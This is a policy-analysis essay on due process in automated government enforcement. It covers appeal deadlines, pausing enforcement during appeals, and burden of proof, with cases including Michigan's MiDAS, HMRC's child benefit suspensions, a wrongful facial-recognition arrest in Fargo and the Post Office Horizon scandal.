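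The benefits agency UWV has a similar problem with disability claims because it doesn't have enough doctors to assess them. It paid about €5.4 million in penalties in 2021 and €26.5 million in 2025, based on adding the figures for applications and objections in the Nederlandse orde van advocaten's *Tijdelijk buitenwerking stellen van bestuurlijke dwangsomregeling in de WIA* (2026). Most of this was the smaller penalty that doesn't require a court. Since that penalty is at most €1,442 a case, the 2025 payments represent at least 17,000 late decisions.

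Until late 2025, suing over a late decision sped up a person's case. UWV gave priority to people who sued, because court penalties could become expensive, but not to people who only sent a notice. With a fixed number of doctors, moving one case forward moves others back. The penalty therefore helped people who sued by making others wait longer, and there is no reason to think it shortened the average wait.

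UWV then stopped prioritizing anyone and began handling cases in order of arrival. This is fairer to people who don't sue, but it means a court penalty no longer brings a faster decision. In May 2026 a court in The Hague concluded that UWV had deliberately chosen to leave people in uncertainty for a long time and accept the financial consequences.

The scheme also takes staff time. The government proposed suspending the smaller penalty for these disability claims, partly to free staff to decide cases. The Nederlandse orde van advocaten expects this to backfire because people will go to court instead and win larger penalties. It suggests that clerical staff or software could process the claims, since checking whether a deadline has passed requires only a date. The requirement to send a notice also causes disputes. A case-law bulletin from the Dutch judiciary (de Rechtspraak, 2026) describes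 one over a notice that arrived in January 2024, which the benefits office said was one day too early. A Rotterdam court ruled on the dispute in January 2026.

Penalties did not prevent the long delays in these figures, but the delays might have been even longer without them. No comparison with a similar agency outside the scheme is available to check this. The figures are also only indirect evidence about appeals against debts, because most of the immigration cases and many of the disability cases concern first decisions on applications.

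A penalty speeds up decisions only if the agency can work faster and finds that cheaper than paying. UWV couldn't quickly recruit the doctors it needed. The cap also weakens the incentive, because once a case has cost €1,442, another month of delay costs the agency nothing more unless the person sues. An agency trying to minimise penalties would decide cases that were about to become late and leave the oldest ones waiting.

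Daily payments are easier to justify as compensation. The bar association argues that they acknowledge a wrong and partly make up for it, even when they don't produce a decision. The Council of State, whose judicial division hears many of these disputes, does not regard them as compensation. If compensation is the aim, the agency should pay without waiting for a notice and keep paying for as long as it is late.

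### When does the harm become permanent?

Deadlines should be shorter when delay does more lasting damage. Let $R$ be the number of days from the wrong action until the first serious harm that a later correction can't undo. The person needs $a$ days to notice the error and appeal, and the agency needs $c$ days to carry out a favourable decision. The deadline for deciding the appeal, $T$, should then satisfy

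$$T \le R - a - c.$$

Suppose an agency wrongly stops the benefits of someone whose savings will last 35 days. If the person takes 10 days to appeal and the agency takes 5 days to restart payments, a decision has to come within 20 days of the appeal. For a debt, the first irreversible step might be a report to a credit bureau on day 150. If the person needs 30 days to appeal and the agency needs 20 days to clear the debt from its records, the decision has to come within 100 days of the appeal.

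Official statistics usually leave out $c$. In June 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States (2026) adopted separate guidance on paying people after they win a benefit, including how to calculate the amount and how to tell them what to expect.

Agencies can also increase $R$. If they don't report disputed debts to credit bureaus, the deadline can safely be longer. When $R - a - c$ is zero or negative, no appeal will be fast enough, and the check has to come before the action. This is true of arrests, because someone can't get back even one day in jail.

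The table gives possible limits based on this reasoning. The 90-day limit for debts matches the maximum period in *Mallen* and the limit the Vermont judge chose. US federal rules already require states to provide food assistance within seven days to applicants in urgent need, so a two-week limit for subsistence income is demanding but not unrealistic. The remaining limits are judgments that an agency should revise once it knows when its own errors cause lasting harm.

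| What is at stake | When harm becomes permanent | Limit | If the agency misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | At once | Check before arrest, and again within 48 hours | Release, unless a judge finds independent evidence |
| Subsistence income | When money for food or rent runs out | 14 days | Interim payments until the decision |
| Debt | When credit damage, eviction or bankruptcy begins | 90 days | Enforcement stops and the person can go to a tribunal |
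| Small fine | When the agency adds a surcharge or suspends a licence | 180 days, or before that step if sooner | The fine lapses |

These limits are for typical cases. If a $500 deduction would use up someone's rent money, the agency should treat the debt as a threat to subsistence income.

### 163 days after a face match

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent 163 days in custody after facial recognition linked her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She says she had never been to the state.

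A suspect had used a fake identity card at several banks. Police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo ran the card's photo through facial recognition software, which pointed to a picture of Lipps on social media. The Jerusalem Post identifies the software as Clearview AI's. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that the West Fargo police had also submitted surveillance images of the suspect. A match with the card's photo could at most show who was pictured, not who had used the card.

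Officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee on July 14, 2025, on a warrant from a North Dakota judge, according to a police timeline reported by Prairie Public (2026). She arrived at the jail in Fargo's county on October 30. The police chief said his department didn't know she was there until December 5, because jail staff notify prosecutors rather than investigators. A week later her lawyer told police he had evidence she wasn't involved, according to WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*. Prosecutors dropped the charges because of her bank records, and she left jail on December 24, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026).

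ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she was also held in Tennessee over alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, so it is hard to say how many of the 108 days before her transfer resulted from the match. The following 55 days in North Dakota clearly resulted from it, because she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond on the bank charges.

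The case also shows a weakness in the third *Mallen* factor. Independent approval makes a mistake less likely only if the official sees evidence beyond the automated match. A judge had approved the warrant, which formally counts as an independent check against error, but the judge depended on what the police submitted.

She was released 12 days after the lawyer's message about the evidence. Bank records from the time of the thefts already existed when she was arrested. If investigators had been required to check the match within 48 hours of her arrest, wherever she was held, they could have looked for such evidence in July. A deadline that started only when someone told them she was in their local jail would have been much less useful.

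Lipps says she lost her home, car and other belongings, and she is suing for $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). That report appeared on December 2, 2026, which was 506 days after her arrest. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists two other people, one in New York City and one in Orlando, whom police wrongly arrested in 2025 after relying on facial recognition.

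### Would deadlines produce hasty refusals?

An official short of time can meet a deadline by refusing an appeal without reading it properly. The majority in *Heckler* cited a congressional staff report about agencies in New York and New Jersey that had sped up disability cases at the expense of quality and still hadn't fully recovered by 1981. In *Mallen*, the Court noted that even the suspended banker had an interest in avoiding "excessive haste", because an official in doubt might leave the suspension in place.

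This danger is real when an agency is understaffed. In the overloaded queue, reviewers could keep up only by spending a sixth less time on each appeal. A legislature that imposes a deadline without paying for more reviewers or reducing the number of wrong notices is likely to get worse reviews.

But much of the time an appeal takes may be idle time, which a deadline can remove without rushing anyone. The judge in the Vermont case examined summaries of 77 randomly selected reconsiderations, 27 of which had taken more than 90 days. The judge attributed all 27 delays to inefficiency rather than to any necessary step. In the Supreme Court, the government did not dispute that these delays had been unreasonable.

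The consequence of missing the deadline can also tempt the agency to refuse appeals. If the appellant would win automatically or receive a daily payment, refusing before the deadline is the easiest way for the agency to avoid that. The law can change this by making the agency owe the daily payment for the whole period after the original deadline if a tribunal later reverses the refusal.

Suppose the agency has 90 days to review Ines's debt and must pay $10 for every day it is late. She asked for a review on day 20, so the deadline is day 110. The agency confirms the debt on day 95, so under an ordinary rule it owes nothing. Under the provisional rule, it owes $10 a day from day 110 until she gets her money back on day 447, or $3,370. If the appeal had upheld the refusal, the agency would owe nothing under either rule.

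This rule could be unfair to an agency that loses because the person produces new evidence at the tribunal. The Vermont order dealt with a similar problem by exempting cases in which the claimant offered new medical evidence, asked for more time or failed to supply necessary information. Such exceptions should cover only delays that the person causes, not delays caused by the agency's requests for more documents.

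The provisional rule has no effect when people accept a hasty refusal and never go to the tribunal. To detect those errors, independent reviewers would have to re-decide a random sample of refused cases, including some from before the deadline took effect, and check whether the share of wrong refusals had risen.

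## Should enforcement wait until the appeal is decided?

Even an appeal that meets its deadline takes weeks or months. If enforcement continues during that time, people with false debts pay money they don't owe. If it stops, the government has to wait to collect genuine debts, or keeps paying benefits to people who don't qualify. Pausing enforcement until the appeal is decided, known as suspensive effect, therefore moves most of the burden of the delay from the person to the government.

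### Two US cases about stopping benefits

The US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City's procedure for ending welfare payments. A recipient had seven days to ask a senior official to review a proposed cutoff, but could argue against it only in writing. If the official approved the cutoff, payments stopped immediately. The recipient could then ask for a full hearing before an independent state officer, and a recipient who won received the missed payments.

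The Court held that the state had to provide the hearing before it cut off benefits. Welfare paid for food, clothing, housing and medical care, so a mistake could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live". The cutoff also made the mistake harder to correct, because someone searching for food money has less time to argue with the welfare office. State rules required a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within another 12, but New York conceded that it did not meet these deadlines.

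The Court accepted that New York would pay some ineligible people while they waited for a hearing, and would probably never get the money back. It said the state could reduce this cost by holding hearings promptly.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop Social Security disability benefits before a hearing. According to the opinion, reprinted by FindLaw, a state agency had sent George Eldridge a questionnaire and consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist. It then told him that it had provisionally found him no longer disabled, and gave him time to reply. He disagreed in writing, and his benefits ended in July 1972. Justice Powell, writing for the majority, set out three factors for deciding what procedure the Constitution requires:

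- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much further safeguards would reduce the risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

The Court thought disabled workers probably needed their payments less than welfare recipients did, because disability benefits didn't depend on poverty and other aid was available to anyone who fell below subsistence level. It also considered mistakes less likely, since most decisions relied on medical reports, which doctors can explain well in writing.

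In Eldridge's case, the government conceded that a hearing decision took 10 to 11 months from the request. Because reconsideration had to come first, more than a year passed between the cutoff and a decision after a hearing. The Court agreed that the length of a wrongful deprivation was important and that the hardship might be significant, but it found that back payments and the earlier chance to reply were together enough.

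Justice Brennan's dissent noted that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children had to sleep in one bed. Back payments would not reverse the foreclosure. The majority compared the typical needs of two groups, which is a poor guide to the needs of a disabled worker who has no savings.

But *Mathews* is less favourable to automated enforcement than it may seem, because Eldridge received the agency's reasons, could see his file and had a chance to answer before he lost any money. *Mathews* does not excuse an agency from giving people that chance, and *Mallen* and *Barchi* limit how long a later hearing may take.

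### Opposite defaults in Germany and the Netherlands

Under Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an objection or court challenge normally suspends the decision it disputes. The main exceptions are public charges (such as taxes and fees), urgent police orders, and cases where another statute removes the pause. An agency can also order immediate enforcement if it explains in writing why the public interest requires it.

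Even for public charges, the agency should suspend collection if there are serious doubts about whether the charge is lawful, or if collecting it would cause undue hardship that no overriding public interest justifies. The person can also ask a court to suspend collection.

Unlike *Goldberg*, which protects a poor person's current income, German social law gives stronger automatic protection against old debts than against the loss of current income. A challenge to a demand for repayment of past benefits generally stops collection, but a challenge to a decision withdrawing basic income support generally doesn't keep the payments going.

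The Netherlands has the opposite default. Under its General Administrative Law Act, an objection or appeal doesn't suspend a decision unless another statute provides otherwise. The person can ask a judge for provisional relief, which the judge may grant if the matter is urgent.

Under the German default, the agency would normally have had to wait before recovering Ines's $4,200 of past benefits. Under the Dutch default, she would have had to make a second application, to a judge, to stop the deductions while her objection was pending. Someone who has trouble making one application is even less likely to make two. The default therefore matters a great deal even when both systems allow exceptions, but neither default helps a person who never learns of the debt.

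### MiDAS and Grant Bauserman's tax refund

Many people in Michigan were in that position. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced its faulty fraud-detection system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that the system cost $47 million and that the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit.

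MiDAS searched the past six years of claims for discrepancies. It spread people's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt later did with annual earnings, so someone who truthfully reported a week without pay could appear to have lied. When it found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many people had stopped claiming years earlier and no longer checked their accounts, and the agency didn't email, write or phone to tell them to look. If someone didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, the system recorded fraud without checking whether they had made an innocent mistake.

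Any current benefits then ended immediately, and the agency demanded the money back with the fourfold penalty. It often sent the demand to the wrong address or didn't send it at all. People had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the demand only after the deadline. The agency left more than 90 percent of calls to its help line unanswered. Many people faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000, and the state's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. Several of these details are claimants' allegations as summarized by a federal appeals court, not findings after a trial.

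The best-known error rate, 93 percent, comes from an early review of about 22,000 automated findings. The agency did this review and had extended it to 62,784 findings by August 2017. Gilman calls it the agency's own review but also quotes the appeals court, which attributed it to the state's Auditor General.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
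| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings | 62,784 | 70% |

"Wrong" here means that the person had not committed fraud, though some of these people may still have received too much money by mistake. The error rate was much lower in cases with human involvement, but the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. An error rate of 44 percent is still far too high for findings that carry such penalties.

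Estimates of the number of bankruptcies are less reliable. Gilman gives more than 1,000 in one place, which agrees with Ng's figure, and more than 11,000 in another.

Grant Bauserman appealed in time. On December 3, 2014, the agency accused him of fraud and told him he owed $19,910. He protested through its website, and the agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent the case back. On June 16, 2015, while the protest was still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. It then reviewed his documents, concluded that he was entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing, and cancelled the finding on September 30. He was therefore without his refund for at least 106 of the 301 days that the false finding lasted. If his protest had suspended enforcement, the agency would not have taken the refund.

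The case of Teddy Broe, another claimant, shows the limits of pausing collection only when someone appeals. The agency issued its finding against him in July 2014, but he didn't protest until April 2015 because, he said, he hadn't received its earlier messages. To protect people like him, an agency would have to confirm that a notice had arrived before collecting anything, and pause again if someone appealed late for a good reason.

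Both men joined a class action over the lack of notice and a hearing. In 2017 the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled that they had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed this in 2019, holding that the six-month limit for bringing a claim ran from the day the state first took their property. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the same court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy.

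Neither exception applied. Ordinary benefit appeals could decide whether someone had been entitled to payments, but the claimants were complaining about how the agency had taken their property. Justice Viviano, dissenting, argued that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The majority held that the claimants could recover damages if they proved the agency had violated their rights, but it did not decide whether the agency had done so. By then, almost seven years had passed since the agency admitted its mistake about Bauserman. The case later settled, but it would have been simpler to pause enforcement in 2015.

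The problem also continued after this litigation. In 2022, other claimants brought *Saunders v. State of Michigan UIA* because the agency had made them repay benefits before it resolved their appeals.

### Child benefit and missing return flights

Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants whose travel records suggested they might be living abroad. It wrote to ask them for proof of residence only when it stopped the payments. The Public Accounts Committee's announcement of a parliamentary inquiry, *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), confirms that HMRC did not notify claimants first.

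According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC knew that the data could not establish where someone lived. Airlines collect passenger information before departure, so the records included people who had cancelled their trips. The records covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. The same happened to people from Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border.

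In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain. HMRC dropped this check for the main rollout because it had to use temporary staff, who lacked the experience to do it. The Home Office data also covered the previous five years instead of 12 months, a change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout began. People who had travelled to most European destinations received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

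HMRC says staff, not software, made the decisions to suspend. But the computer match selected the cases, and nobody made the check most likely to reveal a false match.

By mid-October 2025, calls from claimants and complaints from members of Parliament had made the problem clear. HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of the month, restored the payroll check and let people confirm their eligibility by phone. The check alone led to 5,327 automatic reinstatements by mid-November.

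HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee that about 14,400 of the claimants had proved eligible by late July 2026 and about 9,300 had not (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 (90 percent) were eligible. These figures could be too high or too low. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't respond, and some of them later proved eligible. But confirming by phone required less evidence, so HMRC may have cleared some people who had moved abroad.

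Early results were especially misleading. At the end of November, HMRC had found only 8 percent of closed cases ineligible, but by February the figure was 41 percent. People who still lived in Britain had answered quickly, while those who had left often didn't answer. In January, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) put reinstatements at 17,000, well above the later figures. HMRC later found errors in how it had recorded the cases, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

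HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore payments. The weekly counts of new cases and the later counts of eligible claimants suggest an average of roughly seven weeks, assuming HMRC suspended eligible families at the same pace as everyone else. About 1,300 of the eligible claimants were still waiting for confirmation at the end of January.

Since March 2026, HMRC has given people at least a month to provide evidence before it suspends payments. By late July it had closed about 650 of these cases and found almost half of the claimants ineligible. HMRC still selects many eligible families, but those that reply in time now face paperwork instead of losing their payments.

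### Comparing harm with public loss

Whether to wait depends on who is likely to be right and what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the enforcement action is wrong, and $W$ the number of weeks until the appeal decision. Let $H(W)$ be the harm to a wrongly targeted person if enforcement continues for that time, and $L(W)$ the public's loss from waiting when the action is right. Waiting is better when

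$$p\,H(W) > (1-p)\,L(W).$$

Suppose both costs grow evenly, so that $H(W)=hW$ and $L(W)=\ell W$. Then $W$ appears on both sides and cancels out:

$$p\,h > (1-p)\,\ell.$$

A longer appeal makes either policy more expensive but doesn't change which one is better.

Suppose 1,000 families each receive £40 a week. Losing that money does £20 of harm a week to an eligible family, even if it is later repaid in full. Paying an ineligible family costs the public £20 a week, because the government recovers half of what it overpays. If 61 percent of the families are eligible, as in HMRC's main rollout, suspending payments during the appeal does £12,200 of harm a week, while continuing them costs £7,800. Waiting is still better after four weeks or a year, by the same ratio.

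In HMRC's pilot, the proportions were almost exactly reversed, and 61 percent of the people investigated were ineligible. On the same assumptions, suspending first would have been better. HMRC took the pilot's result as support for suspending first, then removed the check that had helped produce that result. An agency that changes how it selects cases has to estimate $p$ again. It should also look at distinct groups separately, since an average of 61 percent eligible obscured a rate of 90 percent in Northern Ireland.

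The length of the appeal starts to matter when harm accelerates. Suppose the proportions are again the pilot's, 390 eligible families to 610 ineligible ones, and one eligible family in ten falls behind on rent in week 8, at a cost of £3,000. The average cost per eligible family then rises by £300.

| Length of appeal | Harm from suspending | Public loss from waiting | Better policy |
|---|---:|---:|---|
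| 4 weeks | £31,200 | £48,800 | Suspend |
| 12 weeks | £210,600 | £146,400 | Wait |

The length of the appeal also matters when the public's loss from waiting has a limit. A government that waits to collect a $4,200 debt can still collect it later. The main risk is that the person will become unable to pay in the meantime. If that risk is 5 percent, the expected loss on a valid debt is $210, however long the appeal takes. Suppose collection does $10 of harm a week to someone who doesn't owe the money. If 30 percent of such debts are wrong, waiting is better when the appeal lasts more than 49 weeks. If 85 percent are wrong, as among Michigan's fully automated findings, the threshold is less than four weeks.

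The public loss from waiting would also have been small in the child benefit case. The average family in the scheme has about 1.7 children and would receive roughly £39.50 a week at 2026–27 rates. Paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost about £1.6 million, some of which HMRC could have tried to recover. That is under 3 percent of the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved, mostly by ending payments that might otherwise have continued for years. Suspending first withheld about £4 million from eligible families for an average of seven weeks. Immediate suspension therefore saved too little to justify the harm to eligible families, even if HMRC was right to investigate.

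The choice of $p$ can decide the result. In *Mathews*, Eldridge's supporters could cite a 58.6 percent reversal rate among appealed reconsideration decisions, while the government could cite an overall reversal rate of 3.3 percent. The rate among appellants is the right one to use for a pause that begins only when someone appeals. If a rule requires a hearing before every cutoff, $p$ should instead be the error rate among all cutoffs, which is probably higher than 3.3 percent because some people with good cases never appeal.

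The formula treats a pound lost by a poor family as equal to a pound lost by the Treasury, unless $H$ includes the hardship. It also requires estimates that agencies often don't have. HMRC could at least have estimated $p$ by opening a few hundred cases under the new process without suspending anyone.

### Pausing part of the enforcement

An agency can also continue some kinds of enforcement and stop others. For example, holding back credit reports and bankruptcy proceedings prevents the harms that are hardest to undo, with little loss to the public.

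Another option is to reduce the weekly deduction. A half deduction can be better than both a full deduction and none, because losing the last $50 of a week's income usually hurts more than losing the first. If harm rose in direct proportion to the amount deducted, a half deduction would always fall midway between the other two and could never be the best option.

Suppose that taking $100 a week does $100 of harm to someone who doesn't owe it, while taking $50 does only $25. Suppose also that there is a 40 percent chance the debt is wrong, and that the public eventually loses half of any genuine debt it doesn't collect now. Taking the full $100 then has an expected cost of $40 a week, and pausing completely costs $30. Taking $50 costs $25, of which $10 is harm to the person and $15 is public losses.

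HMRC currently pauses enforcement for a limited time. It gives claimants a month to respond before it suspends payments, and another month before it makes a final decision. This works well when most eligible people can answer quickly. It would have done little for the people in Michigan whose notices never arrived, and it does not protect an eligible person whose appeal continues after the second month.

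### How a pause changes behaviour

When enforcement continues during an appeal, the agency already has the money, so it has little reason to hurry. Mistakes may also cost it almost nothing. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people over the first rollout, about 22 pence for each eligible claimant it had suspended. Pausing enforcement gives the agency a reason to hurry, because it can't collect until the appeal is over. The Court used the same reasoning in *Goldberg* when it told New York to control its costs through prompt hearings.

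The person's incentives change too. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, an internal HMRC document argued that suspending payments would prompt claimants to make contact. The argument has some merit, since someone still receiving money has less reason to open a long questionnaire. But a warning that payments will stop in a month also gives people a reason to reply, and those who reply avoid the suspension.

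An automatic pause may also attract appeals from people who only want more time. Suppose 100 people appeal, 60 of them against false debts. If the pause brings in another 100 who know they owe the money, false debts fall from 60 to 30 percent of those under appeal, and under the decision rule the pause may no longer be worthwhile.

Charging ordinary interest to people who lose their appeals would remove much of the benefit of delay. Higher charges could deter people with good cases from appealing, because they can't be sure of winning. An agency could also ask a tribunal to lift the pause when it has evidence that someone is hiding assets. German law lets the agency order immediate enforcement itself, subject to a court's review, but an agency that trusts a faulty program may be too ready to do so.

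Infoplease's *Goldberg v. Kelly (1970)* recounts Justice Black's dissent, which noted that at least some of the nine million welfare recipients were not truly eligible. Black predicted that if governments couldn't stop payments quickly, they would investigate applicants exhaustively before paying anything, and some needy people would wait longer for help or never receive it. This is a serious argument against letting disputed benefits continue indefinitely, but a weaker one against pausing the collection of old debts, because the agency doesn't have to pay out anything more while it waits.

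## Who should have to prove that the automated finding is right or wrong?

Pausing enforcement protects a person only until someone decides the appeal. If the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, the burden of proof determines who wins. Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties, and a separate rule sets how strong the proof has to be.

### Two duties and a standard

The party with the duty to produce evidence must put forward some evidence on a point before the tribunal will consider it. If the tribunal is still undecided at the end, the party with the duty to persuade loses. The standard of proof is how sure the tribunal has to be. In most civil cases, a fact only has to be more likely than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and American courts use a standard in between, "clear and convincing evidence", for some serious civil claims such as fraud.

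Suppose Ines has lost her payslips, and the agency's only evidence is its computer match. If the match is enough to meet the agency's duty to produce evidence, and Ines then has to persuade the tribunal that it is wrong, she loses. If the agency has to persuade the tribunal that the match is right, she has a good chance, because two similar employer names with identical wages look more like one job than two. If the law treats the $630 penalty as a penalty for fraud, the agency should also have to prove that she hid income on purpose.

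US tax law separates the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the court. A taxpayer who goes to court usually has to show that an assessment is wrong. But under section 6201(d) of the Internal Revenue Code, if a taxpayer has cooperated and reasonably disputes income that an employer or bank reported, the government must produce evidence beyond that report. The government must also prove any fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Section 6201(d) addresses a weakness of data matching, its reliance on reports that may be wrong, but it applies only in court, and most people with a disputed debt never reach court.

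### When silence counts as guilt

An agency that uses data matching can avoid both duties by setting a deadline. A program finds a mismatch, and the agency sends a letter asking for an explanation. If no reply arrives in time, the program records a debt or a finding of fraud. Michigan's MiDAS worked this way, and the state imposed penalties without anyone weighing the evidence.

The number of innocent people this catches depends heavily on how rare real violations are. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 cases, of which 2 percent are real violations. Its program detects 80 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other cases, and 40 percent of the people it flags miss the reply deadline.

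| | Violators | Innocent people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases checked | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 |
| Flagged, with no reply in time | 640 | 1,960 |

The program clears 95 percent of innocent people, but innocent people outnumber violators by 49 to 1, so three-quarters of its flags are wrong. The agency then penalises 1,960 innocent people by default.

An official might reply that guilty people are more likely to stay silent. That may be true, but it isn't enough here. Even if all 1,600 flagged violators stayed silent, 55 percent of the silent group would still be innocent. The general calculation multiplies three ratios to give the odds that a silent, flagged person is a violator:

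$$\text{odds} = \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \frac{0.80}{0.05} \times \frac{s_v}{s_i}$$

Here $s_v$ is the share of flagged violators who don't reply, and $s_i$ is the share of flagged innocent people who don't. The first two ratios multiply to about 0.33, so violators would have to be just over three times as likely as innocent people to stay silent before guilt became more likely than not. When 40 percent of innocent people don't reply, violators can be at most 2.5 times as likely to stay silent. Courts don't put a number on "clear and convincing", but if it meant a 75 percent probability of guilt, violators would have to be more than nine times as likely to stay silent.

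Silence is stronger evidence of a violation when nearly everyone receives the letter and can easily answer it. If only 10 percent of innocent people failed to reply, compared with 60 percent of violators, about two-thirds of those who didn't reply would be violators. Not replying was also a real but imperfect sign of ineligibility in the British child benefit checks. An agency can find out how strong this evidence is in its own system by investigating a random sample of the people who don't reply.

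Replying on time doesn't help someone who has no records. Suppose one in five of the 2,940 innocent people who reply can't find their payslips. If they have the duty to persuade, another 588 lose, bringing the number of innocent people who lose to 2,548, just over half of those flagged. A longer reply period would help people who missed the deadline, but those without payslips need the agency to have the duty to persuade.

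### The Post Office's computer records

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's state-owned Post Office, shows what can happen when people have to disprove a computer record. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches as self-employed contractors, entered their transactions in Horizon. When Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office generally treated the difference as money the sub-postmaster owed. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Post Office prosecuted many of them itself.

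Lee Castleton's case was civil, which makes it the closest to a disputed benefit debt. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 in apparent shortfalls at his branch in Bridlington. He had phoned its helpline dozens of times because he couldn't explain them. In 2007 the High Court held that because he had signed the branch accounts, he had to prove they were wrong. Castleton represented himself and didn't have Fujitsu's records of known faults. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

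The same court took a different view in *Bates v Post Office Ltd*, brought by 555 claimants. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that signing the accounts did not leave sub-postmasters with the burden of proving them wrong. Horizon had given them no way to record that they disputed a shortfall. In a second judgment that December, he found that bugs had caused false shortfalls, that the original version of Horizon was not robust, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Important evidence came from Fujitsu's Known Error Log. The Post Office first questioned whether the log existed and later argued it was irrelevant.

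In criminal cases, the prosecution always formally had the burden of proof. But when the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". The Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a real loss, and had withheld the material defendants needed to challenge it. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024.

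In July 2025, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first volume of its report, which covers the human impact and the attempts at redress. The chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that the system's data was always accurate. He thought it a real possibility that the scandal had contributed to 13 suicides. According to the BBC, he also described other effects, including abuse, financial ruin, divorce and alcoholism.

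The rest of the report has taken longer. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote about the remaining volumes on 8 July, a year after the first volume. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gives September 2026 as the earliest possible publication date and describes even that as unlikely. It also reports that police are waiting for the inquiry's findings before recommending any charges.

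In related cases, Britain's benefits agency, the Department for Work and Pensions, prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support and was still slow to review those cases in July, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required a party relying on computer evidence in an English criminal case to show that nobody had misused the computer, and that it was either working properly or had no fault that affected its output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, according to a House of Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament (*Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

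An older presumption took its place. In the Law Commission's wording, quoted in IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), courts will presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Commission made clear that this included computers, and according to Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, it had breath-testing devices in mind. It also assumed that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* criticises that reasoning and mentions a bug in the courts' own software that made evidence disappear or appear lost. Sub-postmasters could not check Horizon's results against a second Horizon system, as a driver can check a breath test by blowing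 into another device.

The presumption formally shifts only the duty to produce evidence. The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) explains that once a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove that it worked. But the best evidence of a malfunction is usually in the fault logs, which the other side or its supplier controls. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) records that in February 2026 Baroness Levitt, the justice minister handling the issue in the Lords, accepted that this could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants".

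Keeping section 69 might not have prevented the Horizon convictions. According to DIGIT, the government holds that they resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption would protect people from a party that misleads the court. Section 69 was also easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted evidence from a store detective with no computer expertise that the shop's tills had been working. A Post Office or Fujitsu employee could have given similar evidence about Horizon.

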